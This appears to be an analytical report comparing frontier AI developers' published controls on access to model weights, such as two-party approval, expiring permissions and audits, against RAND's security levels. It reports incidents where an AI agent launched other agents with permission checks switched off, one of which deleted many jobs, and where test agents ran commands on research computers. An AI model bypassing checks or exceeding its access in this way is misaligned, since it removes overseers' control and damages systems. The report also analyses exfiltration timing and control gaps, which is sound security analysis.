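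The February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable security controls. One requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights and "other sensitive resources", which is slightly broader than the 2025 rule. Another requires privileged cloud identities to re-authenticate every hour. A third rejects operations on sensitive resources unless they come from approved network locations, which makes stolen credentials less useful on a thief's own computer.

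The hourly limit is the only period Anthropic gives there for privileged access. Like the security-key rule in RAND's SL2, it applies only to proof of identity, so the engineer's permission could still last a week. A thief who had stolen her session but not her security key would lose access within the hour.

An hour of access can still be long enough to steal a model's weights. Anthropic describes its models' weights as "multi-terabyte", and a three-terabyte model takes 40 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the company limited outgoing data to 1% of that speed, copying the model would take almost three days, and the thief would have to re-authenticate more than 60 times. Hourly re-authentication therefore protects the weights much better when Anthropic also limits the speed of outgoing data, but the company hasn't published its limit.

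Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, the ten controls still include two-party approval and hourly re-authentication, and sophisticated insiders are still out of scope. Anthropic also stated that no frontier AI developer could currently defend against such insiders and the most capable states.

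The August report gives another reason to doubt the 2025 argument for excluding insiders. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of using its models without safeguards, for example by checking customers more strictly. If so, a threat model that treated theft as the less likely route will become less accurate as those defences improve.

The public version has also become less informative. In February, the two-party rule was the only one of the ten controls with a note that Anthropic had redacted part of its description. By August, the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten and, according to ai.rud.is, didn't identify which six. If the two-party rule is among them, its caveat could be trivial or could exempt a whole team.

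Two incidents in the August report show the limits of rules about employees' requests. In the first, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents, so Anthropic found out only because of the damage. According to ai.rud.is, the company now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the checks.

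Anthropic describes two-party control as a rule for employees. It hasn't disclosed whether an agent can request access to model weights, or whether an agent working for an employee inherits a permission that a colleague approved for that employee. The second question is more urgent because, before the permission expires, an agent could do far more with it than the employee could.

In the second incident, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They could send it requests for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The incident is therefore not evidence that two-party control failed, but it shows that access to a model and access to its weights need separate rules.

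### Who checks Anthropic's controls

In 2025, Anthropic said it had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, certificates for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems), and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud security certification. None of these establishes that permissions to access model weights expire on time. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires permissions to expire, and Anthropic didn't specify which systems were covered, so research systems may not be included.

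Outside auditors had also examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected a further audit to test whether a sample of the controls worked. Such an audit could check that each of 50 access grants had a second approver and ended on time. Version 3.4 (July 2026) doesn't repeat that expectation. It provides for a third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its security works.

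Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but the security controls are listed in a different part of that report.

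Employees provide another check. At least 200 must receive the unredacted reports, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. They may well notice if the two-party rule works differently from its description, because some of them presumably have to follow it.

### OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2024, describes an internal service called AccessManager that sends each access request to the approvers listed in a policy for that resource. Access to storage containing sensitive model weights required multi-party approval. Access to sensitive resources expired after a specified period, and employees who didn't renew it went back to having no special access.

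An engineer at OpenAI would therefore have followed much the same process as one at Anthropic. She would have requested access to the storage, waited for the approvals, and lost access at the end of the period. OpenAI didn't publish how long access lasted, how many people had to approve it, what positions they held, or whether a renewal needed the same approvals as the original request. If an engineer could renew with one click, she would have had standing privilege in practice.

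OpenAI used GPT-4 in AccessManager to suggest narrower roles to employees who might otherwise have requested a broad one, which supports just-enough access. The model only made suggestions, and people were still responsible for approvals.

Two other controls match parts of RAND's benchmark. Engineers needed multi-party approval to merge code into OpenAI's infrastructure deployment branch, so one person couldn't quietly change the systems around the weights. The research network also allowed outgoing traffic only to approved internet destinations. That makes it harder to send weights to a thief's server, but it doesn't limit volume, so an approved destination could still receive a whole model.

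All of this described OpenAI's practice in mid-2024. The company didn't commit to keeping it, and has since trained several generations of models.

### The Preparedness Framework and the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards, including security controls, for models that reach its "High" level of capability. An appendix lists illustrative safeguards, including strictly limited, justified and regularly audited access to model weights, multifactor authentication for staff, and periodic access reviews.

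The appendix doesn't mention a second approver or an expiry date for access to weights. An engineer with permanent access could fit the description if she had a good reason for it and someone reviewed it periodically. The framework is therefore weaker on this point than the practice OpenAI had described ten months earlier. Anthropic's policy is similarly less specific than its reports.

OpenAI covers insider threats more broadly than Anthropic, because its framework's threat modelling doesn't exclude employees who can access the weights. But the framework doesn't specify how capable an insider the controls should stop, so the aim has no measurable target.

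In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety document it published with the model) referred to the company's earlier descriptions of how it protects model weights. The card listed access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on outgoing traffic and an insider-risk programme. It didn't specify how many people must approve access or how long approved access lasts. The reference to earlier descriptions suggests that the 2024 design was still broadly in use, but doesn't confirm that any particular rule was.

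OpenAI's framework calls for independent auditors to validate its security controls regularly. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers products such as its service for developers and the business versions of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the research systems where employees work with model weights.

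In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran commands on the company's research computers, which showed that approval rules for staff don't protect internal systems if programs can get in another way.

### Both companies against RAND's SL3 and SL4

In this comparison, "met on paper" means the company has described a matching control, whether or not anyone has tested it. "Not met" means the company's own text rules out the protection. "Not disclosed" means the control may or may not exist. The OpenAI column is based on the 2024 account, version 2 of the framework and the GPT-5 system card.

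| RAND's rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: nobody has persistent access, and people renew their permissions | Met on paper, period not disclosed | Met on paper in 2024, period not disclosed |
| SL3: several people, including a key executive, approve each full copy | Partly met: a second employee approves access | Partly met: multi-party approval for access |
| SL3: two people approve updates to sensitive code | Partly met: additional reviews on some changes | Partly met: multi-party approval for infrastructure code |
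| SL3: security staff review sensitive actions first | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SL3: at most 20 people can copy the weights | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SL3: protection covers insiders with access | Not met | Partly met: insider threats included, with no stated level |
| SL4: minimum delay before changes to the weight interface | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SL4: hardware limits total output | Partly met: network limits on speed, rate not disclosed | Not disclosed |
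| SL4: no one or two people can enter the storage area unchecked | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The first row reflects a favorable reading of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes people with "persistent access" to systems that process weights. The definition may be meant to cover every possibility, or some administrators may actually have such access. Permission to run a machine doesn't necessarily include permission to read the weights on it, but a skilled administrator can often use the first to gain access to the weights.

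The second row matters most for the engineer's request. Both companies would require her to get approval before accessing the weights, which is much better than letting her act alone. But RAND recommends requiring approval to copy the weights, with an executive involved.

Neither company has described a procedure for emergency access to the weights. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some existed, but these could be old systems that the company hadn't yet converted. It is also possible that one on-call engineer can reach the weights alone when the approval system fails. RAND's SL3 doesn't expressly rule this out, but its ban on persistent access and its rule on full copies would make it hard to justify.

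In 2024, Anthropic explained that it withholds details because it has to balance transparency against protecting "sensitive security details". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it redacts text partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

That is a good reason to keep the approvers' names and any known weaknesses secret. It is a weaker reason to keep the maximum length of a grant secret. Anthropic has already disclosed publicly that privileged cloud sessions need re-authentication every hour, and stating that weight permissions never last longer than, say, eight hours would give attackers little extra help. It would also give employees and auditors a specific limit to check.

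In its policy, Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap for stronger security as "not hard commitments," though it promises to grade itself on them publicly. One project was a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, had put less effort into the corresponding physical security, and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

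Anthropic's largest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends that developers whose systems can do this have security close to SL4 and protection against employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but its deadline for the security improvements is several months later.

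## What other developers have committed to, and outside assessments

Amazon describes two-person rules and permissions that change with an employee's shifts, which is more than Google DeepMind or Microsoft includes in its safety framework. But Amazon doesn't specify whether two people must approve copying model weights. Outside experts have estimated that most leading developers are at or just below RAND's SL3, but they haven't published evidence that would let anyone check.

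### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company recommends a security level for each. Rijo (2026) reported in September, in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, that version 3.1, from April, was still the newest edition.

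| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's comment on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft |
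| Manipulate people in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | The speed-up would come from whole systems, not just the model |
| Fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google | SL4 | Security should be exceptional, but the whole field must adopt it |

Google DeepMind's own level, SL2+, builds on RAND's SL2, which does not cover insider threats. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company's examples include insider risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response, but not a second approver or an expiry date for access. Google DeepMind says only that SL3 "may include" measures "designed to prevent unilateral access", which seems to mean requiring a second approver.

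In its framework, Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles behind RAND's security levels but expressly leaves out the concrete measures, including the rule that several people approve each full copy of the weights. An engineer at Google might well need a colleague's approval to copy an SL3 model to a second data centre, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

The levels are also recommendations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, overstates them when it describes the company as committing to a higher standard for misuse risks. Google DeepMind can keep developing or deploying a model that falls short of the recommended level if it judges the security adequate for another reason. One reason it gives is that the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so it could use a competitor's poor security to justify its own.

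This argument has some logic, since protecting one model achieves little if a thief can easily steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But it doesn't apply to the most capable model in the world, which has no equal and is the one a thief would most want.

The case for SL2+ on weapons also has a weakness, because a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and publish them or sell them to the less capable people the model would help most. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak "could be highly damaging" but still recommends SL2+.

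Outside the framework, Google's engineers called for multi-party approval in their 2020 book on secure systems, as a way to remove direct human access to production systems. They also discussed how short-lived credentials can fail in a long outage. These passages concern Google's systems in general, so they don't establish who must approve access to Gemini's weights or when that access ends.

### Microsoft's restricted teams and Amazon's shift-based permissions

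Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's description of SL3. Microsoft gives only core research, safety and security teams access to the weights of its most capable models, but it doesn't say how many people that includes.

Microsoft also promises "access control list hygiene", which presumably means periodically reviewing who has access and removing people who no longer need it, but it doesn't say how often. It says models that pose a critical risk will likely also require tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth.

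Microsoft cites SP 800-53, SOC 2 and RAND's report as sources of good practice. An outsider can learn little from this about access to weights, because no SP 800-53 baseline includes dual authorization, SOC 2 lets companies design their own controls, and Microsoft doesn't name a RAND level that it has to reach.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is much more specific. The company published it for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, were still using it in January 2026. An appendix describes these controls:

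- Two-person rules apply to all code check-ins and to unspecified "more sensitive operations".
- Software continuously updates permission groups according to employees' jobs and whether they are on call.
- Employees must prove their identity again at least once a day, with a hardware token.
- People who don't work in a data centre every day have to apply for temporary access to it, limited to a particular task.
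- Staff who run the data centres can't log in to the software on the machines.

Amazon's on-call rule comes close to time-bound access. If an engineer is on call one week in eight, Amazon's software could remove her production rights for the other seven. That is a big improvement on standing privilege, though someone who stole her login during her on-call week could have days to use it rather than two hours. Amazon doesn't say whether the rule applies to researchers who work with weights, who may not have on-call shifts.

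Researchers can also make local, temporary copies of model data for experiments, as long as the copies are encrypted. Encryption protects the data if a laptop is lost, but not from a researcher who has the key. A researcher needs a second person to make such a copy only if Amazon counts copying as a sensitive operation.

Of the three, only Amazon describes a procedure for emergency access. Operators who need emergency access to its cloud services must first pass checks and get permission. Amazon logs everything they do and raises alarms for some sensitive actions. It doesn't say whether a person grants the permission, or what happens if the permission system itself has failed.

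The appendix describes Amazon's existing practice, and the company says its security measures for frontier models will "build on" it. That is weaker than a promise to keep each control, but the appendix still gives employees and regulators specific statements to compare with what the company does.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the framework doesn't answer the question, so the control may still exist.

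| Question | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does access expire? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Some permissions follow job and on-call status, maximum period not disclosed |
| How many approvers? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Two, for some actions |
| Which actions need them? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Code check-ins and "more sensitive operations" |
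| How many people have access? | Not disclosed | Core research, safety and security teams, number not disclosed | "Smallest number" for production systems, figure not disclosed |
| Is there an emergency route? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes for some cloud services, not disclosed for weights |
| Who checks? | Penetration testers and internal reviewers | Internal auditors, the board and, where appropriate, outside red teams | Internal auditors, with outside reviews of one hardware system |

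### Meta, xAI and openly released weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which introduced the framework, explains how Meta tests models and decides whether to release them, but not who can access the weights. Access to weights is now a practical concern for Meta because in July its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) put that model at the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control.

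xAI has accepted some access rules through the EU's Code of Practice, because it signed the chapter on safety and security. Under the Code, only people and software that need unreleased weights may have them, and xAI must check their authorization at least every six months. An engineer could keep permanent access and copy the weights alone without breaking either rule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed too. Meta declined, so it hasn't accepted even the six-month check.

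Chinese developers have published little comparable text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 developers, none of them Chinese. Several leading Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, have openly released weights, which removes much of the reason for rules restricting privileged access.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so time limits on engineers' access and second-approver requirements can no longer keep the weights secret or recall the copies. Meta says its framework applies to both open and closed models, but for an open model the decision that matters is whether to release it.

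Even so, a developer that publishes its weights has three reasons to control access beforehand. It may decide after testing that a model is too dangerous to release, which is only possible if nobody has leaked it. Publishing is an irreversible export, so it makes sense to require two people to approve it. And an engineer who secretly altered the weights before release would spread the change to everyone who downloaded them. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, that even if China's openly released models caught up with American ones, rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other's models and training data.

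### Outside assessments of laboratory security

METR's comparison quotes each policy under headings such as capability thresholds and model weight security. It shows which subjects each developer covers, but it doesn't measure how strong the controls are. METR describes weight security as preventing access by "unauthorized actors". Read literally, that leaves out an authorized engineer who copies the weights by herself. METR used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, and some of the policies have changed since.

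The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compares eight developers, including three from China (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), on whether outsiders could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It lists the frontier weights of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "protected", and notes that both companies have released the weights of smaller models. "Protected" seems to mean that the company hasn't published the weights, so a company could get that entry even if 1,000 employees had permanent access to them.

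In a talk that FAR.AI's page dates to 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated which RAND levels frontier laboratories had reached, which neither comparison does. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly to SL3, a few advanced ones might have been starting on SL4, and some were much lower. She said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave no scores for individual companies.

Thiergart's estimate is worth taking seriously because she works with the industry, although she also co-leads a project that exists because she thinks security is too weak. The overall level is less telling than her statement that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to cut back on this. Ending a researcher's access when a time limit expires does not delete a copy already on the researcher's laptop.

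*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around May 2026, rated frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 without giving a method for the estimate. It noted that Anthropic's software allowlisting matched an SL4 measure, but that the company's limits on outgoing data fell short of SL4 because the network enforced them instead of the hardware.

The two estimates suggest some progress, but they come from different people, and neither includes a method for scoring a company that meets half of a level's rules. SL2 and SL3 differ greatly on access, since RAND's bans on persistent access and on single-person copying both begin at SL3. Readers therefore can't tell from an estimate of "somewhere around SL3" whether one engineer can copy the weights.

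The later estimate may be generous. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic stated in August 2026 that no frontier developer could defend against sophisticated insiders, including employees who can request access to the weights. If Anthropic is right, no frontier developer fully meets SL3's aim, even if some have most of its controls.

### How much developers should disclose

*Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes companies' descriptions of security for their riskier models as "either vague or missing entirely". Vague descriptions are a problem mainly because a company with weak controls can publish the same ones. The paper recommends that companies name the improvements they can make now, set dates for them and report progress against public milestones.

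Developers answer that disclosing security details helps attackers. Microsoft says it will be "judicious" about sharing sensitive security information. Google DeepMind attaches confidentiality conditions even to information it might share with governments about a dangerous model. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its redactions.

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. This principle partly supports the critics. An access system that is safe only while nobody knows its grants last eight hours isn't very safe, because an intruder who gets in will soon find out. But access controls also depend on people, and once attackers know who an approver is, a company can't replace that person as easily as it can replace a key.

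Some details of access controls are riskier to disclose than others. The maximum length of an access grant, the number of approvers and the list of actions that need their approval give an attacker little help. The exact limit on outgoing data is more sensitive, because a thief could use it to plan a leak slow enough to go unnoticed. Amazon has already published two of its two-person rules, which makes it hard for other developers to argue that the existence of such a rule must be confidential.

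Disclosure should also cover internal versions of a model. According to the essay, companies keep versions without safeguards for research, and some versions never go through a full evaluation. These would be more useful to a thief than the public model. A two-person rule for "frontier weights" would be much less valuable if it left them out.

### What an independent audit could confirm

An audit could test the claims without revealing the design. Suppose a developer states that no access to weights lasts more than eight hours, that two people approve every copy and that at most 20 people can ask for one. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could check this in five steps:

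1. Search the company's systems for every place that stores the weights, and every account that can read them. The search should include AI agents, cloud staff and researchers' laptops. The company's own list isn't enough, because it will omit any copy that the company has forgotten.
2. Use the access logs to calculate how long each grant lasted.
3. Match every copy in the storage logs with approvals from two different people.
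4. Have an authorized engineer try to copy a dummy file, with the same protections as real weights, without a second person. She should try the normal route and then the emergency one.
5. Publish the totals, such as the longest grant, the number of copies without two approvals and the number of emergency uses.

The public would learn whether the rules work, but not who the approvers are or what software they use. If checking every grant is impractical, an auditor could check a random sample. If 1% of grants failed to end on time, an auditor who checked 300 of them would have only about a 5% chance of finding no failures.

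Amazon's Nitro system, the hardware beneath its AI computing machines, is a partial precedent. Amazon designed it so that none of its staff can log in to the main board, and says outside security reviewers have validated this approach. If the design works as described, an Amazon technician would have no direct way to read Anthropic's weights from the machine, which bears on the dispute over whether cloud staff could reach them. But the outside reviews examined the design, which is weaker evidence than tests of the running system, and they don't cover a researcher who has permission to open the weights.

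The developer usually pays for the audit and can narrow its scope. Logs can show that a second person clicked "approve" but not that that person understood the request. The auditor would also need privileged access for step one, and that access should expire too.

Thiergart suggested that governments could reward developers for better security, for example with cheaper electricity once they reach a certain level. A government that did this would need an audit of this kind, because companies would have a financial reason to overstate their level.
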